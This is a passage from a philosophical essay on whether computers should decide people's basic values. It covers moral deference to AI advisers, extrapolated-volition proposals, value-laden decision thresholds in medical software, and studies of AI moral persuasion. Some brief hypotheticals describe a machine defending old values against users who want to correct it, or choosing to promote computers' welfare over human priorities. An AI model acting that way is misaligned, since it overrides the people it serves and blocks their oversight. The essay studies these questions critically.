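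Machines could still help people become who they want to be. If the status-conscious man asks a program to help him spend less time thinking about promotions, he has chosen the new priority and the program only has to find a means. Moor's limit allows this, but it would not allow him to ask the program to decide what a better person is and turn him into one, however sincerely he wanted to improve.

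### Do basic values stay the same?

Moor thought his limit would leave computers plenty to do, because our basic values "remain fairly constant and humans rarely decide to change them". The history of slavery casts doubt on the claim that they are constant. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature, a view hardly anyone would defend today. Attitudes to religious persecution and the subordination of women have also changed a great deal.

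One reply is that people kept their basic values and corrected their factual beliefs. Slave owners valued happiness too, and many of them defended slavery with false claims about the people they enslaved. Correcting such beliefs explains part of the change but probably not all of it. Suppose slavery adds 10 units of happiness to the life of each of 100 owners and takes 5 units from each of 1,000 enslaved people. The total is +1,000 if only the owners count and −4,000 if everyone does. Two people could agree on these figures and still disagree about slavery because they disagree about whose happiness counts. Someone who moves from one view to the other has changed a basic value, even if she calls that value "happiness" both before and after.

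Moor's other claim, that people rarely *decide* to change their basic values, is more plausible. Those values usually change through upbringing, experience and argument. Rawls allowed that reflection might bring about "a radical shift" in someone's sense of justice, and treated even firm convictions as only provisionally fixed. But a person who changes in this way finds that she can no longer believe what she used to, which is quite unlike picking new values from a list. A machine could therefore also change people's values without deciding what those values should be. For example, software that chooses what millions of people read could do so while its designers were trying only to increase advertising revenue.

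Moral change is also a problem for the argument that we should protect our present ends, because a slave-owning society could have used the same argument to stop a machine from questioning slavery. We consider abolition an improvement, but we judge it by values that abolition helped to spread, so our approval alone is no more proof than the scores in the table.

A better reason for confidence is how some of the change came about. The emblem of the British abolitionists showed a kneeling man in chains and the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" With it, they appealed to what people already believed they owed a brother and asked them to apply that belief consistently. Moor's limit allows this kind of revision, since it only prevents a computer from making the decision for people. But their machines would also have to accept the revision. A machine that defended the old values against its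 users, like the realistic agent whose designers want to correct it, would technically comply with Moor's limit but still stop people from deciding for themselves.

### Unjustified, unwise or impossible?

People who say that computers should never decide our basic values could mean that delegating these decisions is impossible, unjustifiable, or unwise. Each claim needs different support.

In one sense, a machine can't decide people's basic values, because nobody can make a person value friendship by decree. But a government could let a machine decide which priorities courts, hospitals and other machines must follow, whatever citizens privately cared about. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, suggests by contrast that we can't keep computers from choosing values, because values are intertwined with the way computers make decisions.

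The claim that nobody could justify the delegation is too strong, even on Moor's own test. Suppose the happiness-first and understanding-first groups are about to fight over which priorities will govern their society. Each has a 50% chance of winning, and fighting would cost each side 10 points by its own scoring. Each can therefore expect

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(28 + 20) - 10 = 14$$

If they let a machine choose between the two sets of priorities instead, each group will get at least 20. Both groups have a good instrumental reason to delegate, although neither can show that the machine will choose the right priorities. So Moor's third premise is mistaken. People can use the values they already hold to judge the consequences of delegating a choice of basic values, and sometimes they will find that delegating is better.

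Whether the delegation is wise depends on what else the machine might choose. Suppose there is a probability *p* that it will promote the welfare of computers instead of either group's priorities, and that both groups would score that result at 0. If it is otherwise equally likely to choose either group's priorities, each group's expected score is 24(1 − *p*). Delegation is then better than fighting as long as *p* is below about 42%. But if both groups would score that result at −1,000, delegation is better only if *p* is below about 1%. The groups could remove this risk by letting the machine choose only between their priorities.

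A bad choice of basic values would also be unusually hard to correct. A traveller whose software books the wrong train notices when she arrives late, because she still wants to be on time. If a machine changed what people wanted, they would judge the result by their new values and might see nothing wrong with it. They could not detect the mistake from a long record of satisfied users, because a machine that had taught people to be satisfied with anything would have the same record.

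## Could a machine judge values better than people do?

People can also be blind to their own moral mistakes, as most members of slave-owning societies were. If their values were worse than ours, and not just different, then some judgements about values are better than others. A machine might make better judgements than we do, which would again be a reason to let it decide.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath's book *Moral Knowledge*, reviewed under the same title by Phillips (2020), adopts the working hypothesis that people can gain moral knowledge in any of the ways they gain ordinary empirical knowledge. One such way is to believe an expert, as most of us do about the age of the universe. But many people who trust astronomers on that would hesitate to take anyone's word on whether eating meat is wrong. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* presents this as a puzzle for moral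 realists, because if there are moral facts for an expert to report, it is hard to see why believing the expert should be suspect.

### Taking someone's word on morality

Moral deference means accepting a moral judgement because someone or something else makes it, and not because one grasps the reasons for it. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines a phone app that answers moral questions as a map app gives directions. He distinguishes three kinds of deference, each more troubling than the one before:

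- **Empirical deference** relies on someone's knowledge of ordinary facts, such as whether fish feel pain.
- **Derivative deference** relies on someone to apply values you already hold. You might ask a priest who shares your faith whether to lie to your parents when they ask if they were good parents.
- **Foundational deference** means adopting a new value on someone's word, when nothing you already valued supports it.

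Moor's limit matters most for foundational deference, but a priest who decides for you whether honesty outweighs honouring your parents may also be setting one of your priorities.

Critics of moral deference object that a person who defers can learn what is right without understanding why. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) treats moral understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why lying to a patient is wrong can follow an explanation of why, give one in her own words, and work out what to do in a similar case. Being told only that it is wrong doesn't give a person these abilities, just as a description of cycling doesn't enable anyone to ride a bicycle. Hills also argues that a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but his action has no moral worth. McGrath (2023) similarly accepts that deference can provide moral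 knowledge, but holds that it doesn't provide the ability to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.

In *Moral Deference*, the philosopher David Enoch argues that, other things being equal, people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong. He concludes that deferring to an expert who is less likely to be mistaken can be admirable and even obligatory.

Suppose a newspaper editor makes 20 decisions a year about whether to publish private details of someone's life, and later regrets six of them. Her deputy objected to all six at the time and made only two mistakes of his own. If she followed his judgement, four fewer people a year would suffer an unjustified intrusion. She might understand her decisions less well, but it seems wrong to let strangers be harmed so that she can develop her own moral judgement.

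The two sides partly agree. Hills accepts that children and some adults with poor judgement may defer. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it and should sometimes believe the women who point it out. Howell thinks deferring is often right, and that the shortcoming is usually in the person who needs to do it. Enoch's argument is strongest when a mistake would harm other people, while the loss of understanding matters more when a decision mainly shapes the life of the person making it.

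Hills's argument applies equally to machines, because it concerns the person who defers. She learns no more from a machine's unexplained verdict than from a friend's. Making the machine more trustworthy would not help either. Howell imagines losing his memory and discovering that he used to think abortion was wrong. It would be odd for him to adopt that belief just because he once held it, although he would readily accept his former self's word for his wife's name. His former self had no reason to deceive him, so distrust can't explain the difference.

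Enoch's argument applies to machines only if people have evidence that a machine makes fewer moral mistakes than they do. The editor has such evidence about her deputy, because she came to agree with him. But she kept most of her values while she changed her mind about particular stories. If a machine had changed her basic values first, her later agreement with it would be much weaker evidence that it makes fewer mistakes than she does.

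### An adviser that applies your own values

One response is to build a machine that doesn't need better values than its user. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, start from the ways people fall short of their own standards. Someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know what it is made of or where the rubbish from a particular bin goes. Their proposed software would help her in four steps:

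1. It learns her moral criteria. If she has no explicit theory, it asks what she thinks is right in various situations and works out rules from her answers.
2. It gathers the facts that matter by those criteria.
3. It compares her options.
4. It recommends the option that fits her criteria best, and may rank the others.

The artificial adviser is based on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the non-moral facts, can consider them all at once, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer would give everyone the same verdict, but the adviser would tell a user only what she ought to do given the principles she holds, so a Catholic and a utilitarian could get different advice about the same facts.

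This is mostly derivative deference, and it fits within Moor's limit as long as the user supplies the values. But the user's answers may not settle her priorities. Suppose a shopper has always paid an extra £1 for fair-trade coffee and an extra £1 for free-range eggs. Her choices show that each is worth at least £1 to her, but not which she cares about more. If she has only £1 to spare, the adviser can ask her which she prefers, but if it guesses, it sets the priority itself.

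Giubilini and Savulescu also want moral experts to install "moral filters", so that the adviser won't help anyone plan a murder or a theft. They compare these filters to the basic rules that liberal societies enforce even on people who disagree with them. The filters restrict the user's values, but people choose the filters, so they don't breach Moor's limit. Giubilini and Savulescu also hope that the adviser might become a "persuader" and move its users towards more objective moral codes, which is harder to reconcile with the limit. The adviser would need a way to judge which codes are better, and the user's own values can't always provide one.

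The adviser could lead people to reconsider their values even without persuading anyone. A woman who tells it that she is a utilitarian might learn that, by her own principle, she should give most of her income to charity. She could then give more, or she could decide that utilitarianism is too demanding and reject it. If she rejects it, she does so for her own reasons, after the machine has shown her what it implies. Reflective equilibrium allows this kind of help.

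### Sparrow's objection

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks something is wrong even with asking a machine for moral advice. *Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) describes Adam, whose father is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults an app that accurately predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise. He does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

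Sparrow considers Adam foolish and shallow, and contrasts him with Brian, who uses an app to calculate the interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a mechanic decide how to repair his car. Anyone competent could solve Brian's or Charles's problem for him, because it doesn't matter who does the reasoning. But Adam's dilemma is his own, and if he later feels remorse, it will be about what *he* did, however good the app's advice was.

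Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow adds that the weight of moral advice depends on who gives it. Words that are profound from someone who has lived through a similar loss can be banal when printed on a tea towel. Machines have no life history to show that they understand what is at stake, and no face or body to express that understanding, so they cannot "stand behind their words". Sparrow concludes that machines have no moral authority and can give ethical advice only in the way a book can.

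Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, changes the story so that an AI called Hal has observed Adam long enough to predict most of his choices. Adam cannot decide, and time is running out. He knows his father better than anyone else does, and Hal knows Adam best, so he asks Hal which choice would fit his own values and his father's. He accepts that he is still responsible for the choice. With these changes, Adam no longer seems foolish. Gogoshin also points out that someone could read a message on a tea towel, think it over and decide to live by it without knowing anything about who put it there.

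The reply works for an adviser that applies Adam's values but, as Gogoshin acknowledges, it doesn't show that Hal can judge them. If Adam would keep his father alive mainly because he dreads feeling guilty, an accurate prediction of his choice would only reflect that dread.

Sparrow's example also helps his case because the patient is Adam's father. Suppose instead that a doctor has to decide which of two strangers gets the last ventilator. She may feel remorse afterwards, and the decision is hers in that sense. But the strangers have a strong interest in her choosing correctly and little interest in whether she does so alone. If a machine made fewer mistakes in such cases, its lack of a life history would be a poor reason to ignore it.

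*The Testimony Gap*, a later paper by Sparrow and colleagues (2025), argues that if machines can't be held responsible for what they do, this also affects when their outputs can give people reasons for belief. A friend who gives you her word can be held responsible for it, but a machine can't. A thermometer can't be held responsible for its readings either, yet people rely on those readings because they can check them. Whether a machine's moral verdicts can be evidence in the same way depends on whether people can check those too.

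People can also learn from a machine without treating its verdict as evidence. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) distinguish deference from inspiration. Sonja defers to Rahij if she takes his word that it is raining, but not if he points at the window and she sees for herself. In another example, he jokes that she has messed up the statistics in her new paper, and she thinks back over her analysis and finds a real mistake that he knew nothing about. Landes and colleagues argue that moral advisers should work this way, ideally by asking questions as Socrates did. The user would then rely on her own grasp of the reasons, so neither Hills's objection nor Sparrow's would apply.

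But inspiration works only when people can grasp the reasons themselves, just as Rahij can show Sonja the rain only because she can see. If a machine understood ethics much better than people do, some of its conclusions might rest on reasons that nobody could follow, even with patient questioning. People would then have to defer to the machine or do without those conclusions, the ones where its better judgement would be most valuable.

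### How much should a machine's moral opinion count?

People who can't follow a machine's reasons can still give its output some weight without obeying it. The conditions for withholding deference that Lange proposed in 2025 belong to what he calls a "total evidence" view, in which a person weighs the output of a reliable AI system together with her other reasons. Lange developed the view for factual questions and thought that few current systems would meet its standards even there. Some narrow medical imaging systems come close, because they have been through rigorous clinical trials.

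Suppose a woman thinks there is a 70% chance that it would be wrong to move her father into a care home against his wishes. A machine advises her that it would be permissible. If the machine is right about such questions with probability *r*, whichever answer is correct, and she has no other new information, her odds become

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{permissible})} = \frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{1-r}{r}$$

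If *r* is 0.9, the probability that the move is wrong falls to about 21%, and she should probably change her mind. If *r* is 0.6, it falls only to 61%. If *r* is 0.5, the advice is no better than a coin toss, and her estimate should stay at 70%.

So she needs to know *r*. Meteorologists can find out how reliable their forecasts are by counting how often it rains on days when they gave an 80% chance of rain. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of those days. But nobody can count how often a machine's moral verdicts are right without already knowing the right verdicts.

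There are partial substitutes. Howell notes that people agree on many moral questions, such as whether torturing someone for fun is acceptable, and that we can test an adviser on questions we can judge well ourselves before relying on it for others. The Uehiro Centre post *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?* describes doing something similar with people. Its author deliberately leaves many moral questions to better-informed people with a similar outlook, and sometimes examines their reasoning to make sure he agrees with it.

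These checks can expose a bad adviser, but they are less useful for predicting how a good one would handle hard questions. A machine could condemn torture and theft every time and still give absurd advice about whether truth matters more than relief from suffering. The Uehiro Centre post raises the same worry about a machine that outperforms people 99.99% of the time. Its rare failures may be much stranger and harder to anticipate than a sensible person's mistakes, which usually stay within certain bounds.

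Lange's conditions would also require people to withhold deference more often in ethics than in medicine. One condition is that a comparably reliable authority disagrees, and thoughtful people almost always disagree on hard moral questions. Another is that the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable. Nobody has shown what that area is for choices between basic values.

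The machine's opinion may also not be independent of human opinion, because language models learn largely from what people have written. If a model trained on the books of a slave-owning society produced a defense of slavery, a reader who treated it as further evidence would be counting the same prejudice twice. The formula above assumes that the advice adds something to what she already knew, and it adds less the more it repeats the opinions around her.

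### How people respond to moral advice from machines

Many people already rate moral advice from machines highly. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues asked Americans to compare advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. On average, they rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. But the raters had no independent way to check which advice was correct. A high rating for correctness shows that the advice matched their views or persuaded them, and advice that flattered them could also get a high rating.

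Other experiments test whether people follow the advice. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted Solomon Asch's classic studies, in which people went along with a group that gave obviously wrong answers. They gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas, most of them about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. On 12 of the dilemmas, the advice went against generally accepted moral norms. A control group answered without any advice. The other participants were in one of three groups of about 40:

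- One group heard the answers of six actors on a video call, who posed as fellow participants and always agreed with each other.
- Another heard bare answers from what they believed was an AI system.
- The last heard answers from the supposed AI with a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm.

The AI was really a hidden assistant playing recordings in a robotic voice. Venerina and colleagues scored conformity on a scale where lower numbers meant more conformity. The average was 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave only answers. The difference between the actors and the AI that gave reasons was not statistically significant. People conformed much more to the AI when it gave reasons, by about 0.8 standard deviations.

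Participants also wrote down an answer privately after speaking. The spoken and written answers differed 56% of the time in the group with the actors, 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons, and 0.8% with the AI that did not. Venerina and colleagues infer that the actors mostly produced outward agreement, whereas the AI's reasons changed people's minds.

The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its size. Venerina and colleagues describe their score as the distance from the control group's answers, but they treat a small distance as conformity to advice that was supposed to contradict those answers. They also call the scripted advice deontological, meaning that it follows moral rules even when breaking them would have better results, yet one of their sample justifications favours the option that "preserves more lives". So it isn't clear which way the advice pushed people.

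If the effect is real, it complicates the case for advisers that explain themselves, because giving reasons was meant to protect people's judgement. In this experiment, the researchers had fixed the AI's answers in advance, and a short justification still made them much more persuasive. One participant said the AI had made the issue clearer but the decision was entirely their own. Venerina and colleagues cite similar findings by Krügel and colleagues (2023), whose participants tended to follow ChatGPT's moral advice and underestimated its influence.

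Hills's account suggests a way to tell persuasion from understanding. A person who has grasped a reason should be able to apply it to a similar case without help. Researchers could remove the AI, change a morally relevant detail of the case, and see whether participants adjusted their answers. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that people can gain moral understanding from others by working through a question together rather than simply deferring. A test like this would show whether people can also gain it with a machine. It would not show that the reasons were good, since people can learn to apply a bad principle skilfully.

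### Letting a machine work out what we would value

A more ambitious approach is to ask what people would think if they were better informed and reasoned better. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) proposes building human moral judgements into AI and correcting them for ignorance, confusion and bias. Its test case is deciding which patients should receive donated kidneys.

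In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who gives him box B goes against his request but does what he would have wanted if he had known more. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should treat our values in this way:

1. People specify a procedure for working out what humanity would want, instead of giving the machine a list of values.
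2. The machine predicts what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together.
3. It looks for wishes on which these improved versions of people would agree.
4. It acts on those wishes, and holds back where they conflict or where it can't predict them. Yudkowsky thought that preventing something should take less agreement than doing it.

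The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this general approach "indirect normativity" in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that earlier generations made serious moral mistakes and that we are probably making some too, so a machine that permanently enforced our present values would preserve our errors. He also considers telling the machine to work out what is morally right and do it. This instruction assumes that there is a moral truth to find, whereas Yudkowsky's version depends only on facts about what people would want.

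Defenders can argue that neither version breaches Moor's limit, because the machine discovers an answer rather than choosing one. If people set a procedure that has only one correct result, the machine just calculates that result, much as an official who counts votes doesn't decide who wins the election.

But people have to make value decisions to design the procedure. Suppose 70% of the improved humans would want to ban meat and 30% would not. The machine will impose the ban if the procedure requires 60% agreement, but not if it requires 80%. The result might also change if the procedure counted the interests of animals directly. Whoever sets these rules decides whose interests count and how much, even if they never say they are choosing values.

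The description of the improved humans raises the same difficulty. The prison guard who pities his prisoners and wishes he didn't would pity them less if he were more like the person he wishes to be. Learning more about the prisoners might make him give up that wish, but the result could depend on whether the machine models him as learning first or changing first. If the procedure doesn't specify the order, the machine has to choose one, and in doing so it may choose the guard's values for him.

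The comparison with counting votes also fails because other people can check the count by recounting, but nobody can check the machine's result by interviewing the improved humans. In Howell's terms, people who accepted the result would at best be deferring derivatively, without knowing how the machine had applied their values. If the result included values they don't hold and can't see the point of, accepting it would be hard to distinguish from foundational deference.

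Yudkowsky considered letting someone look at the outcome and veto it before the machine acted. A veto would guard against a disastrous error in the procedure or the prediction. But that person would judge the outcome by present values, as a slave owner with a veto might have done in rejecting abolition. A stronger veto would therefore protect people better from the machine's mistakes, but it would also make their own mistaken values harder to correct.

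Indirect proposals therefore move much of the decision about values to the choice of procedure, and the machine decides the rest wherever the procedure is vague. This can still be worthwhile, because people who disagree about values may agree on a fair way to settle the disagreement, as the happiness-first and understanding-first groups could when the alternative was fighting.

People could also use the extrapolation as a forecast, without giving the machine any power to act on it. If the machine predicted that most citizens would stop eating meat once they knew more about how animals live, citizens could learn more and see whether they wanted to stop. This would test one small part of the prediction, and any change in their values would come from reasons they had considered themselves.

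## Can decisions about means be kept apart from decisions about values?

People could make every explicit decision about basic values themselves and still lose control of those values if machines settled questions of value in the course of other work. Moor assumed that this need not happen. In his view, people would set the basic values and their priorities, and computers would look for the best ways to serve those values.

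Deborah Johnson, a computer ethicist at the University of Virginia, argues in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that nobody can keep computers from choosing human values, because of the nature of values and the way computer decision-making involves them. If she is right, Moor's limit on delegating decisions about values could do harm, because people who believed they were respecting it might stop looking for the values their machines already apply.

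### The values behind a yes or no

Rudner (1953) raised a version of this worry before Moor did. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, he argued that scientists cannot avoid ethical judgements, because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

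A program that turns a probability into an action faces the same problem. Suppose software reads breast scans and estimates the probability *p* that each woman has cancer. It can recall her for more tests or send her home. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed cancer, each compared with making the right decision. Recalling her has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and sending her home has an expected cost of *pM*. Recall is therefore better when

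$$(1-p)F < pM, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Suppose two clinics use this software. One treats a missed cancer as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and the other treats it as 5 times as bad. A woman with a 10% probability of cancer could go to either clinic.

| | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost of a missed cancer** | 20 | 5 |
| **Recall if the probability is above** | 4.8% | 16.7% |
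| **Expected cost of recalling her** | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Expected cost of sending her home** | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| **Decision** | Recall | Send home |

The two clinics disagree about how much needless worry and testing is worth accepting to find one more cancer. Neither is wrong about the facts, and the scan cannot settle the disagreement.

Real clinicians disagree at least this much. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) describes ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In discussions, clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds for advanced surgery ranging from 5% to 40%. By the formula, a surgeon who operates at 5% treats a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as unnecessary advanced surgery, while one who waits for 40% treats it as 1.5 times as bad. Factual differences, such as how risky the operation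 is at a particular hospital, may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

Programmers commonly count a case as positive when its probability is at least 50%, a practice that *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) calls a convention without a clear principle behind it. A 50% cut-off is right only if a false alarm and a miss are equally bad. Few patients would consider them equally bad in the case of cancer, and the panels that write clinical guidelines generally recommend other thresholds. A developer who keeps the default builds a judgment about the two errors into the software, even if nobody made that judgment deliberately.

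*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) makes the priority explicit for a system that helps allocate kidneys from deceased donors. The system can keep a kidney in the normal sequence of offers or take it out of sequence. If wrongly keeping it in counts as a loss of 1 and wrongly taking it out counts as a loss of β, the system should keep it in when the probability that it belongs there is at least 1/(1 + β). The paper evaluates seven values of β, from 0.1 to 9, which give thresholds from 91% down to 10%. People still have to choose a value for β, and they could not work it out from better predictions.

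Even this formula simplifies the values involved, because it treats all correct decisions as equally good and minimises average cost. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) points out that a decision-maker may also be averse to risk, give priority to people who are worse off, or care about what people deserve. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) quotes the philosopher Felicitas Kraemer and her colleagues, who conclude that people with different values "may have a rational reason to design such algorithms differently".

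### Could the machine just report probabilities?

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let the people who act on it judge how bad a mistake would be. For example, a batch of vaccine might go to children or to laboratory animals, and no single verdict of "safe enough" would suit both.

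If machines worked this way, Moor's boundary would hold. The screening software would report 10%, and each clinic would apply its own threshold. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) holds language models to a similar division of labour. In one of its test cases, a model has to say whether to insure a machine against failure. It is given the machine's temperature, speed, torque and tool wear, and the price of the insurance, but not what an uninsured failure would cost. The correct answer is to report the probability of failure, point out the missing cost and make no decision. If the owner supplies both costs, the model can decide without choosing any priorities of its own.

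Rudner anticipated a reply like Jeffrey's. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and so must have judged the evidence for it good enough. But someone can be 10% confident of rain without first accepting a theory about her own confidence. Still, the people who receive a report usually need it in a fixed form. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Suppose an adviser has to call a flood "unlikely", "possible" or "likely", and her evidence puts it on the border between two of these. Her choice of word should depend partly on whether it would be worse to alarm the town needlessly or to reassure it wrongly.

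Software that reports an exact number avoids that problem, but the number depends on earlier choices. Heather Douglas, among other philosophers, argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that values also have a proper role before the final verdict. Her best-known example is research on whether dioxin causes cancer. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Dioxin looks more dangerous if the borderline slides are counted, so the decision to count them depends partly on whether it would be worse to overstate the danger or understate it.

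The definition of "cancer" can have a similar effect. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never harm the patient. Suppose the woman's 10% probability of cancer consists of a 4% probability of a dangerous tumour and a 6% probability of a harmless one. The first clinic recalls women whose probability is above 4.8%, so it will recall her if "cancer" includes both kinds. If the software's designers count only dangerous tumours, and treat finding a harmless one as a false alarm, the clinic will send her home. The designers can therefore change whether she is recalled without making a false prediction or changing how heavily a missed cancer is weighed against a false alarm.

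The data may also measure something other than what people care about. A hospital that wants to help the patients in greatest need might train a program to predict spending, because it has records of spending but not of need. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one costs the hospital £4,000 a year and the other costs £1,500 because she can't take time off work for appointments. A program that predicts spending accurately will rank the first patient higher, and the hospital will give the second less help even though her need is the same.

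A defender of Jeffrey can ask for fuller reports. The screening software could give separate probabilities for the two kinds of tumour, and the hospital could measure illness directly. These changes would help by revealing many hidden priorities. But no report can cover every way of drawing the categories, and the choice of what to leave out will sometimes affect who gets treated.

Values also affect how much evidence we need to judge whether a machine is competent. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses the Fragile Families Challenge, in which research teams tried to predict how the lives of children and their families would turn out. The predictions were poor. If researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes can't be predicted well, governments may neglect a useful tool. If they wrongly conclude that they can, governments may waste money on programs that harm the people they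 are supposed to help. Moor was right that competence is an empirical question, but how much evidence we should demand before answering it depends on how we weigh these risks.

### Does the computer choose these values?

So far, people have made all the choices, or failed to make them. Johnson makes a stronger objection, that computers can't be kept out of choosing values. Her earlier paper with Verdicchio, *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values* (2024), helps show how far this claim goes. They reject the common idea that designers can put values "in" a machine, and define a value as whatever a person or group considers important. Code consists of ones and zeros, which mean something only because people agree on how to interpret them. For example, a programmer who lets 0 stand for "male" and 1 for "female" has left some people out.

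The main example is an experiment in which researchers advertised jobs in science and technology on a social network. They meant the advertisement to be neutral between the sexes, but fewer women than men saw it. The network's algorithm auctioned each user's attention, and other advertisers paid more to reach young women, so showing the job advertisement to women cost more. The auction rules, combined with advertisers' budgets and their ideas about who buys what, produced this result, although nobody had written a preference for men into the code.

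This example partly supports Johnson's objection, because a person who inspected only the program would not have found the priority it produced. Fixing the code alone might not remove that priority, since other advertisers would still be willing to pay more. A system can end up serving values different from the ones people chose, even when they chose carefully in advance.

But the example also counts against the claim that the computer *chose* a value, at least in Moor's broad sense of deciding. The algorithm compared bids and never weighed equal opportunity against cheap advertising. Johnson and Verdicchio themselves hold that values remain in human beings. So a computer's decisions can give one value priority over another without the computer having decided that it should.

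Read literally, Moor's limit allows this, because the machine did not decide how much equality matters. But that does not help a woman who never heard about the job, which suggests that the limit protects people less than it seems to.

### When the goal itself is vague

Moor's division of labour works best if people can state their goals clearly enough for a machine to pursue them, but often they can't. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai argued that people deliberate about their ends as well as their means. Henry Richardson later described one way of doing this, which he called specification. A person specifies a goal by adding details about what it requires, when and for whom, so that anything that meets the detailed version also meets the original.

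Suppose a town council asks a program to design a bus network that serves the town well. With the buses available, the program finds two plans. One runs frequent buses along the main roads, carries 9,000 passengers a day, and leaves 3,000 residents more than a kilometre from a stop. The other sends buses down every side street, carries 6,000 passengers a day, and leaves only 200 that far away. Both could count as serving the town well. If the program picks one, it has decided what "well" means, which matters a great deal to a pensioner who can't drive.

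The council cared about convenience and about isolated residents before it bought the software, but had never said how much each should count. It would therefore be misleading to call this a choice of means, because the council had no definite goal. The program has not invented a new basic value either, since the council already cared about both.

The same thing happens with basic values over longer periods. Johnson and Verdicchio note that respect for persons had no connection to medicine until the 1970s, when people began to interpret it as requiring doctors to get patients' informed consent before experimenting on them. Once people accepted this interpretation, consent was part of respect and not just a means to it, so an experiment without consent was disrespectful even if it harmed nobody. People still dispute what respect for privacy requires. Some companies think they have respected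 it when customers agree to a long policy, while activists consider such agreements a sham.

A machine that acts on "respect", "privacy" or "fairness" therefore needs some interpretation of the word. People can supply one, but they cannot foresee every case in which it will need more detail. This problem is the strongest support for Johnson's view because it arises even with careful designers and good data. It applies to any agent that pursues a vague goal in unfamiliar circumstances, including a human employee.

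### Making rules and applying them

We already let employees interpret goals without thinking that they have taken over the organisation. Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, explains this by distinguishing original decisions from derivative ones. The governing body of a sport makes original decisions when it writes the rules, and a referee makes derivative decisions when he applies them. Lawmakers and judges divide their work similarly. Alrawashdeh argues that computers may make derivative decisions but not original ones, because someone must be responsible for an original decision and computers are not moral agents.

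She describes a woman in her early twenties who arrives at a hospital with chest pain. The guidelines class young women as low risk for heart problems, so a nurse puts her near the end of the queue, and she has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were flawed, the people who wrote them are responsible, not the nurse who followed them. Replacing the nurse with a program would not change this.

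Alrawashdeh's rule is stricter than Moor's. It would stop a university from letting a computer set its admissions criteria, even if the university knew what it wanted from its students. Moor's rule would allow this, because the criteria would be means to that end. Alrawashdeh also accepts that the line between original and derivative decisions is often blurry. If the hospital's guidelines said only "treat the most urgent cases first", the nurse would have to decide what makes a case urgent. And if a program learned to order the queue by imitating thousands of past decisions, there might be no guideline writer to hold responsible.

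Moor's layoff case shows how to look for the original decision. Managers decided to cut jobs instead of dividends, to cut a fifth of the jobs, and to protect long service instead of skill or need. The computer only sorted the staff by seniority, so by saying that it had decided on the layoff, the spokesman exaggerated its competence and hid who had made the value decisions.

Yet even sorting can require an interpretation. Suppose one employee joined 12 years ago and spent three of those years at home with her children, while a colleague joined ten years ago and has worked ever since. She is senior by date of joining, but he is senior by years worked, ten to nine, and she may lose her job if that is the measure used. If the managers never said how to count a break, a programmer's choice or a payroll system's default setting determines how much the company values raising children. This gap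 is much easier to close than the one in the bus example, because the managers could have settled the question in a sentence.

Many people see a difference between making rules and enforcing them. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which a company appointed either an AI system or a person to check that it met ethical standards. In one study, participants rated a bank at 5.24 on a seven-point scale when an AI did the checking and at 4.21 when an executive did. They also suspected the AI less of ulterior motives.
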